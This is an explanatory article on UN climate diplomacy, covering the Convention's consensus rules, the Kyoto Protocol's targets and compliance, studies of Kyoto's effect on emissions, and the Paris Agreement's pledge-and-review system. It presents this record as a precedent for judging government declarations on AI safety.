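# Climate summit pledges alongside fossil-fuel expansion as a precedent for AI declarations

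## How UN climate pledges work and what emissions have done since 1990

Since 1992, governments have met under the United Nations to promise limits on greenhouse gases. These promises range from legally binding treaty targets to non-binding summit statements. Over the same period, the world's use of coal, oil and gas has grown, and many of these governments have approved new coal mines and oil and gas fields. Scholars, officials and campaigners still disagree over whether the promises slowed that growth, had no effect on it, or took the place of firmer limits.

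Since 2023, governments have also signed declarations on AI safety, while several of the signatories race to build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. People use the climate record as a precedent for these declarations because it covers more than thirty years of promises by states about an activity they profit from.

### The Convention and its conferences

The climate summits are held under the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), which the United Nations (1992) concluded in New York in May 1992 and which took effect in March 1994. According to its preamble, developed countries had produced the largest share of past and then-current emissions. Poorer countries have expected them to cut first, and this has been a source of dispute throughout the later talks. As a framework, the Convention sets an objective and some general duties, creates institutions, and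 leaves most of the specific numbers to later agreements, chiefly the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 and the Paris Agreement of 2015.

Nearly every state in the world has joined the Convention, and those that have are called its parties. They meet each year as the Conference of the Parties (COP), from COP1 in Berlin in 1995 to COP31 in Antalya, Türkiye, in November 2026. Article 7, in the UNFCCC's *Full Text of the Convention*, makes the COP the treaty's "supreme body" and requires it to review implementation regularly. A COP can adopt a new agreement, set reporting rules or call on governments to act, but it cannot close a coal mine or tax a refinery. Each government decides whether to take such steps at home.

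The COP takes its substantive decisions by consensus, which in practice means that no party states an objection. The parties never agreed to make this a permanent rule. Before COP1, small island states and Germany had proposed draft protocols with binding emission targets for developed countries. According to Carbon Brief's *The challenge of consensus decision making in UN climate negotiations*, oil exporters led by Saudi Arabia and Kuwait then insisted that the COP could adopt a protocol only by consensus, so that they could block a strong one. Other countries wanted a vote as a last resort. Angela Merkel, who presided over COP1 in Berlin, could not break the deadlock. According to the UNFCCC's own record, COP1 failed to adopt its rules of procedure and decided to apply the draft rules without rule 42, which covers voting.

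The stopgap rules are still in use. SPREP, the Pacific islands' intergovernmental environment agency, notes in a guide for negotiators that they also govern meetings under the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement. Joanna Depledge, a Cambridge researcher interviewed by the American news site Grist, calls the adoption of the rules the longest-standing unresolved item on the COP agenda. Resolving it would itself take consensus, so any country that benefits from the veto can use it to block the change.

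Under rule 16, an item that negotiators fail to finish goes automatically onto the next session's agenda. Power Shift Africa's *What is Rule 16 of the UNFCCC?* describes a 2026 case in which parties could not agree on a text about adapting to a warmer climate and postponed it to the session in Antalya. An objector therefore loses very little when talks fail, since the old text stands and negotiations resume a few months later.

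Some reformers want COPs to vote. Climate Home News' *To reform climate COPs, we should start with the voting rules* proposes a threshold such as seven-eighths of all countries, with dissenters listed in a footnote, and argues that COPs would almost certainly have adopted much stronger language under such a rule. That is probably right, but it is less clear that emissions would have fallen as a result, because a government that loses a vote on coal can still mine and burn it, and its ministers can say at home that they opposed the text.

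### Duties, targets and declarations

News reports tend to call every one of these texts a "commitment", which hides large differences in law.

A treaty duty binds a state under international law once the state has ratified the treaty. The Convention contains several such duties, including one to report on emissions. No police force enforces them, and a state can usually withdraw from the treaty. But while it remains a party, other governments can hold a breach against it, and a court may sometimes rule on the breach.

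An emissions target sets an amount and a date, such as a given percentage cut by 2030. How binding it is depends on the treaty. Under the Kyoto Protocol, developed countries were legally obliged to meet their targets. The Paris Agreement requires each party to write a climate plan, called a nationally determined contribution (NDC), and to report on it, but does not oblige the party to meet the target in the plan.

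A declaration is a text that governments endorse at a summit without taking on a legal duty to act. Since one objector can block a COP decision, governments that want to go further often issue a declaration among themselves during the summit, outside the COP process. Because countries that dislike the text can decline to endorse it, it can be bolder than anything all the parties would accept, but the countries that matter most to the problem may be missing. COP decisions fall somewhere between a declaration and a treaty. The best known is the cover decision, the overall political text that all parties adopt by consensus at the end of the two-week summit. It usually carries political weight but little legal force.

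Much of the dispute over climate diplomacy concerns pledge and review, a system in which each government sets its own target based on what it is willing to do and faces no penalty for missing it. The government later reports on its progress, and experts and other governments read the report and ask questions. After some years, every government pledges again. The alternative is to negotiate all countries' targets together and attach consequences to missing them.

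Pledge and review encourages participation because states that set their own targets have little reason to stay out. Supporters hope that publicity, comparison with neighbours and repeated rounds will lead states to set more ambitious targets. But a state can pledge what it would have done anyway, so a high rate of kept pledges may mean only that governments forecast their own emissions well.

### Fossil CO2 from 1990 to 2026

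The most useful single data series for tracking emissions is carbon dioxide (CO2) from coal, oil, gas and cement, because it starts long before the first summit and covers every country. It leaves out deforestation and other greenhouse gases such as methane. It also counts emissions in the country that burns the fuel, so a country's total excludes emissions from the oil or coal it exports.

The figures below for 1990 to 2015 come from *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (2026), the yearly account by the Global Carbon Project, an international network of climate scientists. They are net of the CO2 that cement reabsorbs from the air, which the project lists separately. The last row is the projection from the next edition.

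| Year | What happened | Fossil CO2, billion tonnes | Average growth per year since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Base year for the early targets | about 23 | |
| 1997 | Kyoto Protocol | about 24 | about 1% |
| 2009 | Copenhagen summit | about 31 | about 2% |
| 2015 | Paris Agreement | about 35 | about 2% |
| 2026 | COP31 in Antalya | about 38 | just under 1% |

The comparison is reliable only to whole numbers, because each edition revises the past figures. According to Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026), the newest edition raised the historical figures by around 0.3 billion tonnes a year, largely because scientists now think that cement reabsorbs less CO2. The revisions do not change the broad result that yearly emissions are about two-thirds higher than in 1990. More than half of the fossil CO2 that people have emitted since 1850 dates from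 after 1992, the year of the Convention.

The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026), published during COP31, projects that fossil CO2 emissions will fall 0.4% in 2026, to 38.2 billion tonnes. Emissions from land use, mainly deforestation and fires, are rising, which brings total CO2 emissions to a record 43.3 billion tonnes, up from 42.8 billion in 2025. Carbon Brief attributes the increase to peat fires and forest damage in south-east Asia during a strong El Niño, the periodic warming of the Pacific. It calculates that the total would have fallen to about 42.6 billion tonnes if land-use emissions had not changed.

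Fossil emissions rarely fall, but there are reasons not to call this fall a peak. The projection ranges from a fall of 1.5% to a rise of 0.6%, so emissions may not have fallen at all. Most of the drop is in oil, down 1.9%, after the Iran conflict closed the Strait of Hormuz and pushed up prices. Coal rose by 0.6%. Glen Peters, a researcher at the Norwegian climate institute CICERO who works on the budget, argues in the Global Carbon Project's announcement that a one-year drop counts as a peak only if structural change drives it. High oil prices are not structural change, though they could lead to it. Drivers who could not afford petrol in 2026 may drive again when tankers move freely, though some will have bought electric cars.

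Earlier shocks support his caution. CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* (2026), a summary by Australia's national science agency, reports that emissions fell 3.3% when the Soviet Union broke up, 1.5% in the financial crisis of 2009 and 5.7% in the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. Yearly data show that they were back above their previous level by 1995, 2010 and 2022 respectively. Fossil emissions also barely changed from 2014 to 2016, the years around the Paris summit, and then began to rise again with no major shock in either direction.

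Growth in total CO2 emissions has still slowed, from 1.7% a year in the previous decade to 0.3% a year over the past decade. Part of the slowdown comes from lower land-use emissions, which Carbon Brief estimates were on average about 21% lower in 2016–25 than in the previous decade. Growth in fossil emissions slowed less, from roughly 2% a year in the ten years to 2014 to about 0.8% in the ten years to 2024. The growth of solar and wind power and electric vehicles now offsets around two-thirds of the emissions that rising energy demand would otherwise add. CSIRO counts 40 economies that grew while significantly cutting their fossil CO2 in 2016–25, up from 22 in the decade before, although together they account for only 26% of the world's fossil emissions. India's emissions, meanwhile, are on course to rise by 4.4% in 2026.

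Emissions are still growing, though more slowly, and CO2 accumulates in the atmosphere. The Global Carbon Project estimates that the world can emit another 150 billion tonnes of CO2 before warming reaches 1.5°C, which is less than four years at the current rate.

### What the series cannot show

The emissions table alone can't show whether the summit pledges worked. CICERO's *New figures confirm* (2025) puts fossil emissions in 2025 at 10% above their level in 2015, the year of Paris, but that rise doesn't prove the pledges failed. Emissions grew about twice as fast in the years after Kyoto as in the years before it, with coal supplying more than half of the increase, yet nobody thinks the treaty's binding targets caused the world to burn more coal. Nor did diplomacy cause the falls in emissions in 1992, when governments signed the Convention, and in 2009, when they met in Copenhagen. The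 slowdown since Paris might be partly due to the Paris pledges, but it might just as easily be partly due to cheap solar panels or a change in China's economy, and the pledges may or may not have helped to make the panels cheap.

The series shows that pledges and rising emissions coexisted for over thirty years, so a signature at a summit does not by itself bring emissions down. The series does not show what the pledges caused, because nobody can observe what emissions would have been without them. Researchers also cannot compare the countries inside the Convention with a similar group outside it, since hardly any country is outside.

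Individual pledges are easier to judge than the whole system, and four questions do most of the work.

1. **What did governments promise?** The answer needs a quantity, a date, a starting point and a list of who signed. Many pledges lack at least one of them, and a pledge without a number is hard to break.
2. **Who checked?** A government may report on itself, or outside experts, other governments, private researchers or a court may examine the result. It matters whether the checker can obtain the data and whether anything follows from a bad finding.
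3. **What happened?** This means the outcome that the pledge was about. A new ministry or a published plan may be a step towards lower emissions, but it is not a reduction.
4. **What would have happened otherwise?** This is the counterfactual, and usually the hardest of the four to answer.

Whether a country kept its pledge and whether the pledge reduced emissions can have different answers. Suppose a country promises to cut emissions by 10% and a recession alone cuts them by 12%. The country has kept its promise, but the promise had no effect. Suppose its neighbour makes the same promise and cuts emissions by only 4%, when they would otherwise have risen by 15%. A count of kept promises would rank the neighbour lower, even though its pledge may have made a large difference. Researchers therefore try to estimate what would have happened without a pledge, using, for example, a forecast made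 before it, a comparable country that did not sign, or a laboratory game played with and without the rule. Each method has its own weakness. The most common is that governments choose whether to sign, and those that do are often the ones that already intended to act.

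## From the voluntary aim of 1992 to the binding targets of Kyoto

Governments tried a voluntary emissions aim before a binding treaty, and much of the argument about non-binding pledges rests on comparing the two.

In June 1988, before either treaty was written, more than 300 scientists and policymakers from 46 countries met in Toronto for the World Conference on the Changing Atmosphere (1988). In their closing statement, they called for CO2 emissions to be cut by about 20% from 1988 levels by 2005, half through more efficient energy use and half through changes in the energy supply. They described this as "an initial global goal", because they thought stabilising the amount of CO2 in the air would take cuts of more than 50%. The participants could not bind their governments, and they did not divide the 20% cut among countries.

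At the Ministerial Conference on Atmospheric Pollution and Climate Change in Noordwijk, the Netherlands, in November 1989, many industrialised countries wanted to stop their CO2 emissions from growing by 2000, but the United States and Japan resisted a date. The *Noordwijk Declaration on Atmospheric Pollution and Climate Change* (1989) set out the compromise. Industrialised nations agreed to stabilise emissions "as soon as possible", and the declaration mentions 2000 only as the view of "many" of them. It kept the Toronto figure as a target for governments to investigate for feasibility. On the closing day, the White House (1989) accurately announced that the United States had agreed to stabilisation as soon as possible, but this agreement committed the country to very little.

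### Japan's proposal and the wording of Article 4.2

Talks on the treaty began in February 1991. More than 150 states took part in five sessions over fifteen months, according to the *Summary of the First Conference of the Parties* (1995). The European Community wanted targets and timetables, but the George H. W. Bush administration refused them.

At the Geneva session in June 1991, Japan proposed a compromise between the two, which it called pledge and review. According to an account quoted in a history blog post, All Our Yesterdays' *June 23, 1991* (2025), states would have signed a convention without commitments, and any targets would have come from their own pledges. The catalogue entry for Japan's paper in the UNFCCC's *Set of informal papers provided by delegations* (1991) describes the proposal slightly differently, as a possible mechanism for implementing commitments defined under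 the Convention. On that reading, pledge and review could have supplemented agreed targets.

Britain and France proposed similar ideas. Opponents saw the proposal as a replacement for targets, and campaigners nicknamed it "hedge and retreat". Several developing countries also disliked the idea of outsiders reviewing their policies. The negotiators dropped the name but kept much of the substance.

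Article 4.2 of the Convention required the countries listed in Annex I, the rich industrialised states and the former Soviet bloc, to adopt policies to limit their emissions. They also had to report on those policies, with the aim of returning their emissions of CO2 and other greenhouse gases "individually or jointly to their 1990 levels". The date appears in a separate paragraph, where the parties merely recognise that a return to "earlier levels" by the end of the decade would help. The article can be read as a duty to adopt policies and report on them, but hardly as a duty to be at or below the 1990 level in 2000.

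In an oral history published by ADST, an American association that records diplomats' memoirs, the US negotiator Robert Reinstein recalls tortured consultations in Washington over the word "aim". He also recalls that Norway and Japan privately supported the American position. Hecht and Tirpak (1995), in a history of US climate policy, described the goal as returning global emissions to 1990 levels by the end of the century, although the aim covered only the Annex I countries.

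### What happened by 2000

The Annex I countries as a group met the aim in Article 4.2, with emissions in 2000 a few per cent below the 1990 level. Events unrelated to the treaty were almost entirely responsible for this result.

The largest fall came from the collapse of Soviet-era industry, which cut emissions in Russia, Ukraine and their neighbours by more than a third. German emissions fell by almost a fifth, helped greatly by the closure of inefficient factories and lignite plants in the east after reunification. British emissions fell by more than a tenth, largely because newly privatised electricity companies replaced coal with North Sea gas. The falls in these two countries brought the European Union's emissions slightly below their 1990 level. Emissions rose by about a seventh in the United States and about a fifth in Canada, and they also rose in Japan. Excluding the former Soviet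 bloc, emissions from the richer members of Annex I were about 8% above their 1990 level.

By 1997, the former communist countries already accounted for nearly all of the fall in emissions among the 36 countries that later took part fully in Kyoto. *Ex-Post Evaluation of the Kyoto Protocol* (Morel and Shishlov, 2014) reports that their yearly emissions fell by 2.22 billion tonnes between the base year, usually 1990, and 1997, while those of all the other countries fell by 0.08 billion tonnes in total.

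It is hard to name a country whose emissions in 2000 were clearly lower because of the aim. The aim had a clearer effect on the negotiations. The Convention required governments to compile emission inventories, which later made binding targets measurable. It also required the first COP to review whether the aim was adequate.

### The Berlin Mandate and the Senate's reply

That review took place in Berlin in spring 1995, when it was already clear that several rich countries would miss the 1990 level. According to the *Climate Change Convention COP-1 Highlights* (1995), a daily record of the talks, France, speaking for the EU, said the commitments for 2000 were insufficient. India wanted a protocol with strict commitments for Annex I countries only, and Russia warned of economic hardship.

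The resulting decision, the Berlin Mandate, declared the aim inadequate and opened talks, due to finish in 1997, on numerical limits for the years after 2000. It also ruled out new commitments for developing countries, which would otherwise not have joined the consensus. The Clinton administration accepted the terms.

In July 1997, five months before the Kyoto talks were due to end, the US Senate passed the Byrd-Hagel resolution by 95 votes to 0. The senators said that the United States should not sign a protocol that bound developed countries unless it also set scheduled commitments for developing countries in the same period. They also opposed any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy. The resolution had no legal force, but a treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and the Berlin Mandate had ruled out new commitments for developing countries. American negotiators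 therefore went to Kyoto to agree a treaty that the Senate was unlikely to approve.

### How the Kyoto Protocol worked

The IISD's *Report of the Third Conference of the Parties* (1997) records that the Kyoto meeting drew over 10,000 participants and ran past its deadline into the following day. The meeting produced individual targets for 38 parties, covering six greenhouse gases. Together, the targets would cut emissions by about 5% from the base year, averaged over 2008 to 2012. Averaging over five years reduced the effect of a single cold winter or recession.

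| Party | Target for 2008–12, against the base year | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| European Union (15 members) | −8% | Met jointly |
| United States | −7% | Signed but never ratified |
| Canada | −6% | Ratified, then withdrew |
| Japan | −6% | Emitted more and bought units to comply |
| Russia | 0% | Emitted far less and held a large surplus |
| Australia | +8% | Ratified in 2007 and met the target with help from the land-use rules |

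The protocol turned each target into allowances, with one unit for each tonne of CO2 or the equivalent in other gases. A country with base-year emissions of 100 million tonnes and a target of −6% received 94 million units a year, or 470 million for the five years. At the end of the five years, it had to hand in as many units as it had emitted tonnes. If it had emitted 480 million tonnes, it needed 10 million more units.

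A country that needed more emission units could buy another country's spare units, or pay for an emission-cutting project in another country with a target and receive units from that country's stock. Neither option increased the total number of units. It could also pay for a project in a developing country through the Clean Development Mechanism. This created new units, so the overall limit held only if the project would not have gone ahead otherwise. EU members could also pool their targets, so that every member complied if the group did.

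The former communist countries had far more units than they needed, because most of their targets were close to 1990 levels and their industry had since shrunk. Critics called the surplus "hot air" because the units represented cuts that had already happened for other reasons. The negotiators knew about the surplus in 1997 and, according to Morel and Shishlov, expected the United States to buy large amounts of it.

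Each government reported its emissions, teams of experts reviewed the reports, and the secretariat compiled the accounts. According to the UNFCCC's *Final Compilation and Accounting Report for the first commitment period*, the final reports went to the country concerned and to a Compliance Committee. A country without enough units to cover its emissions had to make up the shortfall, plus 30%, out of its allowance for the next period. It also lost the right to sell units and had to submit a plan for catching up. There were no fines, and the main penalty was a deduction from the allowance for a period that the country had not yet agreed to join.

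### The United States and Canada leave

Clinton's government signed the protocol in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate. *The Comparative Politics of Climate Change*, a study of six jurisdictions, concludes that the administration lacked the institutional capacity to ratify it over the Senate's opposition. George W. Bush rejected the treaty in 2001. To take effect, Kyoto needed ratification by 55 countries, including developed countries with at least 55% of that group's 1990 CO2 emissions. Without the United States, the treaty depended on Russia, and it took effect only in February 2005, after Russia ratified it.

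Canada ratified the Kyoto Protocol in 2002, but provincial governments fought to protect local industries, and the federal government never imposed policies strong enough to meet the target. In December 2011, with emissions almost a fifth above the 1990 level, Canada announced that it would withdraw. Its environment minister, Peter Kent, estimated that complying would cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars. The withdrawal took effect a year later, about two weeks before the commitment period ended, so Canada never faced the Compliance Committee over its target.

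These departures reduced the share of global emissions that the treaty covered. Morel and Shishlov calculate that the original 38 parties produced 39% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions in 2010, while the 36 that remained produced 24%. Those 36 had a combined target of cutting emissions by 4%.

### Did the countries that stayed miss their targets?

All 36 countries that took part fully in the Kyoto Protocol complied with it, although people often say that the parties missed their targets. Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016) found this in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol*, using the final data, which became available only at the end of 2015. Twenty-seven of the countries kept their own emissions within the limit. The other nine (Austria, Denmark, Iceland, Japan, Liechtenstein, Luxembourg, Norway, Spain and Switzerland) had a combined overshoot of only about 1% of the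 emissions that the treaty capped, and they covered it with emission units from elsewhere.

The common claim is therefore wrong about the countries that Kyoto bound, but their full compliance is weak evidence of effort. The 36 countries beat their combined target by 2.4 billion tonnes a year, and Shishlov and colleagues estimate the hot air alone at 2.2 billion.

Morel and Shishlov, working earlier with preliminary data, recalculated the target as if the former communist countries had received no credit for cuts made before 1997. The combined target would then have been a cut of 22.5%. The 36 countries would have missed it by only 32 million tonnes a year, which the treaty's land-use rules would have covered. With the United States and Canada included, the shortfall grows to about 1.2 billion tonnes a year. Tighter eastern targets and full membership would therefore have forced further cuts,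 while the treaty that took effect allowed the group as a whole to emit roughly what it would have emitted anyway.

Special rules loosened some targets further. Australia could count emissions from land clearing in its base year, which raised its baseline by 31.6% and let later reductions in clearing count towards its target. Iceland left 14% of its emissions out of its national total under an exemption written for very small economies. The targets excluded fuel for international flights and shipping, and emissions from that fuel rose by 52% in the participating countries between 1990 and 2012.

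Part of the fall in western countries' emissions came from a shift from oil to gas and from industry to services. The financial crisis also contributed, as yearly emissions in developed countries dropped by 1.5 billion tonnes between 2007 and 2009. Kyoto may have contributed to the change in energy supply. Compliance figures cannot show how much, so economists have tried to estimate its effect directly.

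### Estimating emissions without Kyoto

Aichele and Felbermayr (2012), in *Kyoto and the carbon footprint of nations*, found that ratifying a binding target reduced a country's domestic CO2 emissions by about 7%. In the working-paper version (2011), they describe studying 40 countries that accounted for more than 80% of world emissions. They measured how each country's average emissions changed between 1997–2000 and 2004–07, then compared the changes in countries with and without targets, allowing for factors such as population, income and EU membership.

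Countries that already planned to cut emissions may be more likely to accept targets, so Aichele and Felbermayr also used membership of the International Criminal Court to estimate Kyoto's effect on emissions. Countries that joined the court were more likely to take on Kyoto targets, but joining a war-crimes court should not in itself change a country's CO2 emissions. The differences in Kyoto membership that court membership predicts are therefore less likely to reflect existing climate plans.

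Aichele and Felbermayr also calculated each country's carbon footprint, which is its domestic emissions plus the emissions from making its imports, minus those from making its exports. Footprints did not fall, and the ratio of imported to domestic emissions rose by about 14 percentage points. This is called carbon leakage, where a limit in one country moves emissions to another. They concluded that Kyoto had at best no effect on emissions worldwide. In a separate analysis of trade between pairs of countries, they found that targets raised the carbon in imports from countries without targets by around 8%.

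The timing calls for some caution. The data stop in 2007, a year before the targets began to apply. Most ratifications came in 2002, just after China joined the World Trade Organization, so a surge of Chinese exports to Europe could be mistaken for leakage. Imports also grew where there was no target. According to Inside Climate News' *Rich Nations’ Greenhouse Gas Cuts Canceled Out by Imported Goods*, emissions within US borders rose by 17% between 1990 and 2008, but by 25% after adjusting for trade. The same adjustment shrank Europe's cut over those years from 6% to 1%. Some of the shift to imports would surely have happened without Kyoto.

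Almer and Winkler (2017), in *Analyzing the effectiveness of international environmental policies*, doubt even the 7%. Before Kyoto, emissions were roughly flat in countries that would later have targets but rising fast in those that would not. A method that assumes both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend therefore attributes to the treaty a gap that was already widening. To avoid this, Almer and Winkler built a separate comparison, called a synthetic control, for each country.

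The idea is to assemble a twin from places without a target. Nada Maamoun, an economist who has used a version of the method, explains it in Climate Foresight's *Yes, it was a success* with the example of Germany. No single country resembles Germany closely enough, but a weighted average of several might. To invent some numbers, the best match could be 50% of one country, 30% of another and 20% of a third. The researcher chooses the weights so that the mixture tracks Germany's emissions and economy for years before the treaty, then leaves them fixed. If the real Germany later emits less than its twin, the difference is the estimated effect of the treaty. In symbols, the effect in year *t* is

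Y₁ₜ − (w₂Y₂ₜ + w₃Y₃ₜ + … ),

where Y₁ₜ is the real country's emissions, the other Ys are those of the comparison places, and the weights w are never negative and add up to 1.

Almer and Winkler's working paper, *Analysing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Policies* (2015), covers 15 western countries. It builds one set of twins from countries without targets and another from US states, whose earlier emissions followed a more similar path. To judge whether a gap between a country's emissions and its twin's could be due to chance, Almer and Winkler repeated the exercise on 19 places without targets. They counted an effect only if the country's gap, relative to the earlier mismatch between the two, was larger than in all 19 places.

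The comparison with other countries showed no significant reduction anywhere. The comparison with US states showed one, in Belgium in 2005, when emissions were 12% below the twin's. Several countries had emissions significantly above their twins', including Finland in six of the nine years. The method can pick up a large shock, since it detected the effect of the Soviet collapse on Poland's emissions.

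The comparison can also be badly wrong for a single country. Norway's emissions in 2010 were 77% above those of its American twin, a gap that Kyoto cannot plausibly explain. France's emissions typically differed from its twin's by about 12% even before ratification, so a true cut of 7% could easily have gone unnoticed.

That is one reason to take the third estimate seriously. *The Kyoto protocol* (Maamoun, 2019) uses generalised synthetic control to estimate the effect for all the ratifying countries together. Pooling can reveal a modest common effect that is lost in the noise of a single country's emissions. Maamoun found that emissions were about 7% lower than they would have been without the treaty. But noise cannot fully explain the disagreement, because the average emissions of Almer and Winkler's 15 countries were not below those of their twins either. The choice of comparison places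 clearly matters. In Climate Foresight's *No, it wasn’t successful*, Winkler says that nobody will ever get a definitive answer, but any reductions were minimal.

Michael Grubb of University College London offers a more generous figure, pointing out that EU and Japanese emissions in 2008–12 were at least 20% below central projections made after the protocol's adoption in 1997. But that gap also reflects everything else the forecasters failed to foresee, including the financial crisis. The evidence best supports a reduction in domestic emissions of between zero and about 7%. Even a 7% reduction in countries with 24% of the world's emissions is less than 2% of the global total, before subtracting any leakage.

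### What binding targets added and what they cost

Japan and Canada offer the closest comparison of what a binding target could do. Both had a target of −6%, and both emitted more than it allowed. Japan could have withdrawn, as Canada did, but it bought emissions units throughout the period and complied. The legal duty was strong enough to make Japan spend money on its promise, but it could not hold Canada once the government there had decided not to pay.

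Morel and Shishlov call the treaty's binding nature limited and virtual in practice, and advise negotiators to spend less time on legal form and more on measurement and reporting. Grubb, by contrast, argues that the efforts of Europe and Japan show how much legal commitments matter. He adds that compliance cost the EU less than 0.1% of its GDP, a quarter to a tenth of what many experts had expected. That low cost fits his view that cutting emissions was easier than feared, but it is also consistent with the targets having required little.

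The strongest evidence for Grubb's view comes from European law. To meet its Kyoto target, the EU opened a carbon market in 2005 that required power stations and factories to hold a permit for each tonne they emitted. Bayer and Aklin (2020), in *The European Union emissions trading system reduced CO2*, estimate that the market cut emissions by about 1.2 billion tonnes between 2008 and 2016, almost half of what EU governments had promised under Kyoto. The EU had failed to agree on a carbon tax in the early 1990s, so it probably would not have built such a market so soon without a binding target and Kyoto's own trading rules to copy. The voluntary aim of 1992 led to nothing comparable. The market worked because companies that broke its rules paid fines, which no government ever did under Kyoto.

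Participation fell under Kyoto, but only partly because its targets were binding. The US Senate objected mainly that the treaty bound Americans and exempted China and India. A binding treaty that covered more countries might have won more votes in Washington, but developing countries would have blocked it. A voluntary text could have kept everyone in, as the Convention had, but with no assurance that anyone would do more. Kyoto ended up with strict accounting for a group of countries whose emissions were already flat or falling, while most of the growth in emissions took place elsewhere.

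Participation shrank further when Japan, Russia and New Zealand declined targets for a second period, from 2013 to 2020. The amendment that created this period entered into force on 31 December 2020, the period's last day. By then governments had returned to pledge and review, a shift that began at Copenhagen in 2009.

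## The Paris Agreement: national pledges under international review

World leaders met in Copenhagen in December 2009, at COP15, to agree on what would follow the Kyoto Protocol's first commitment period. They left with a three-page text, the Copenhagen Accord. About thirty governments drafted it, and the leaders of the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa settled the hardest points among themselves on the last day. When the Danish presidency put the Accord to the full conference, a few countries objected, including Bolivia, Sudan, Tuvalu and Venezuela. Without consensus, the COP could only "take note" of the text. Around 140 governments eventually wrote to the secretariat to associate themselves with it.

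The Accord came with two blank tables, which governments had to fill in by the end of January 2010. Developed countries entered an emissions target for 2020 in the first, and developing countries listed planned actions in the second. Each government chose its own numbers. Developing countries also agreed to report on their actions every two years and to accept "international consultations and analysis". American and Chinese negotiators had fought over that phrase because China did not want outsiders inspecting its figures. A year later in Cancún, the COP wrote the pledges into its formal decisions, and only Bolivia objected.

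Countries producing about 80% of the world's emissions made pledges, compared with roughly a quarter under Kyoto, but many of the pledges repeated existing policy. The European Union promised a 20% cut from 1990 levels, which it had already put into law. The United States took its target of about 17% below 2005 levels from a climate bill that the House of Representatives had passed that summer and the Senate never voted on. US emissions were only about 13% below the 2005 level in 2019 and didn't reach the target until 2020, when the pandemic shut offices and grounded flights. China promised to cut its CO2 emissions per unit of GDP by 40–45% and announced that it had done so three years early, while its total emissions kept growing.

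*Revisiting Copenhagen Climate Mitigation Targets* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2024) checked 34 countries that had set emissions targets for 2020. Fifteen met their targets and twelve failed. The other seven met theirs domestically but shifted emissions abroad through trade, much as Aichele and Felbermayr had found under Kyoto. This record is worse than Kyoto's full compliance, though Kyoto's members could buy credits to cover a shortfall and the Copenhagen countries faced no penalty for missing their targets.

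### Turning pledge and review into a treaty

At Durban in 2011, governments decided to negotiate an agreement with legal force covering all parties, including developing countries. That met one of the demands in the Byrd-Hagel resolution, but binding targets would still not have won the required two-thirds vote in the US Senate. The negotiators therefore made the procedure binding and let each government set its own targets.

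On the last day of the Paris conference, American lawyers objected to the final draft of Article 4.4, which said that developed countries "shall" adopt targets covering their whole economies. "Shall" would have created a legal duty, which would probably have needed the Senate's consent. The French presidency changed the word to "should", and the secretariat read out the change among a list of technical corrections. The conference adopted the agreement shortly afterwards, on 12 December 2015. President Obama brought the United States into the agreement in 2016 without a Senate vote, so a later president could also leave without one.

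The Paris Agreement took effect in November 2016, less than a year after its adoption, whereas the Kyoto Protocol took more than seven years. At its largest, the agreement had 195 parties. Iran, Libya and Yemen were the only parties to the Convention that had not joined.

### One cycle of pledges

Each cycle begins with a party's climate plan, its NDC. Under Article 4, every party "shall" prepare an NDC, communicate a new one every five years and keep one in force. It must also pursue domestic measures "with the aim of achieving" the plan's objectives. The word "aim", which American officials had agonised over in 1992, again means that meeting the target is not a duty. A government that files a plan, adopts some policies and misses its target has arguably complied with the treaty's text, although courts have since begun to read these duties more strictly.

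Under the same article, each NDC "will" go beyond the last and reflect the party's "highest possible ambition". Lawyers read "will" as a strong expectation, weaker than "shall". The secretariat publishes whatever a government sends it and has no power to return a weak plan. In December 2020, for example, Brazil confirmed its goal of a 43% cut by 2030 but raised its estimate of emissions in the base year, 2005, so the same percentage allowed about 400 million tonnes more emissions in 2030. Brazilian campaigners noticed at once, but no Paris body had ruled on the change by the time a new government restored the original level in 2023.

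Under Article 13, each party files a transparency report every two years with its emissions inventory and an account of progress towards its NDC. The poorest countries and small islands may choose how often and how fully to report. A team of experts then reviews the report, and other governments can question the country in an open session. The experts may point out missing data or a faulty method, but they may not judge whether the NDC is adequate. It is hard to observe in real diplomacy whether questions from other governments change what a country pledges, so researchers have tested this mainly in laboratory games.

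Under Article 14, governments assess the world's collective progress every five years, without assessing any single country. The first of these global stocktakes ended at COP28 in Dubai in 2023. Its conclusions, which included a call to move away from fossil fuels, were supposed to inform the NDCs due in early 2025. The next stocktake ends in 2028, ahead of the NDCs due in 2030.

Article 15 sets up a compliance committee of twelve experts and requires it to be "non-adversarial and non-punitive". The committee can open a case itself when a country files no NDC or no mandatory report. It can then talk to the government, recommend help or a plan for catching up, and publish findings of fact. It may not examine the content of an NDC, and it cannot act because a country missed its target. Kyoto's committee, by contrast, could deduct a shortfall from a country's next allowance.

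In its first NDC, the United States pledged to cut emissions to 26–28% below the 2005 level by 2025. Emissions in 2025 were somewhat less than 20% below that level. Even if the United States had stayed in the agreement, the committee could not have considered its failure to meet the target.

### Late plans and the American exits

The deadline for the newest round of NDCs, with targets for 2035, was 10 February 2025. Thirteen parties met it, and about a third of all parties had submitted or announced a plan by the end of that September. Countries could also use the round to tighten their 2030 targets. Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* reports that only 13 did, and that together they produce less than 1% of the world's emissions. None of them belonged to the G20, the group of the largest economies, according to Beyond Coal's *UN “Emissions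 Gap Report 2025”*.

Most of the missing plans eventually arrived. A negotiating draft from COP31, the UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), reports that 167 parties had submitted new NDCs by 18 November 2026, leaving fewer than thirty without one. The same draft counts 140 first transparency reports, which were due almost two years earlier, and 112 completed expert reviews. Under pledge and review, then, most countries file the required documents, but slowly. The binding parts of the Paris Agreement are the procedural ones, so one would expect the law to have some effect here.

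The United States has left the agreement twice. Donald Trump announced the first exit in June 2017, but the treaty did not allow countries to give notice of withdrawal until three years after it took effect, and withdrawal then took another year, so the exit became final only on 4 November 2020. Joe Biden applied to rejoin on his first day in office, and the country became a party again on 19 February 2021. Trump gave notice again in January 2025. The three-year wait no longer applied, and the United States left on 27 January 2026.

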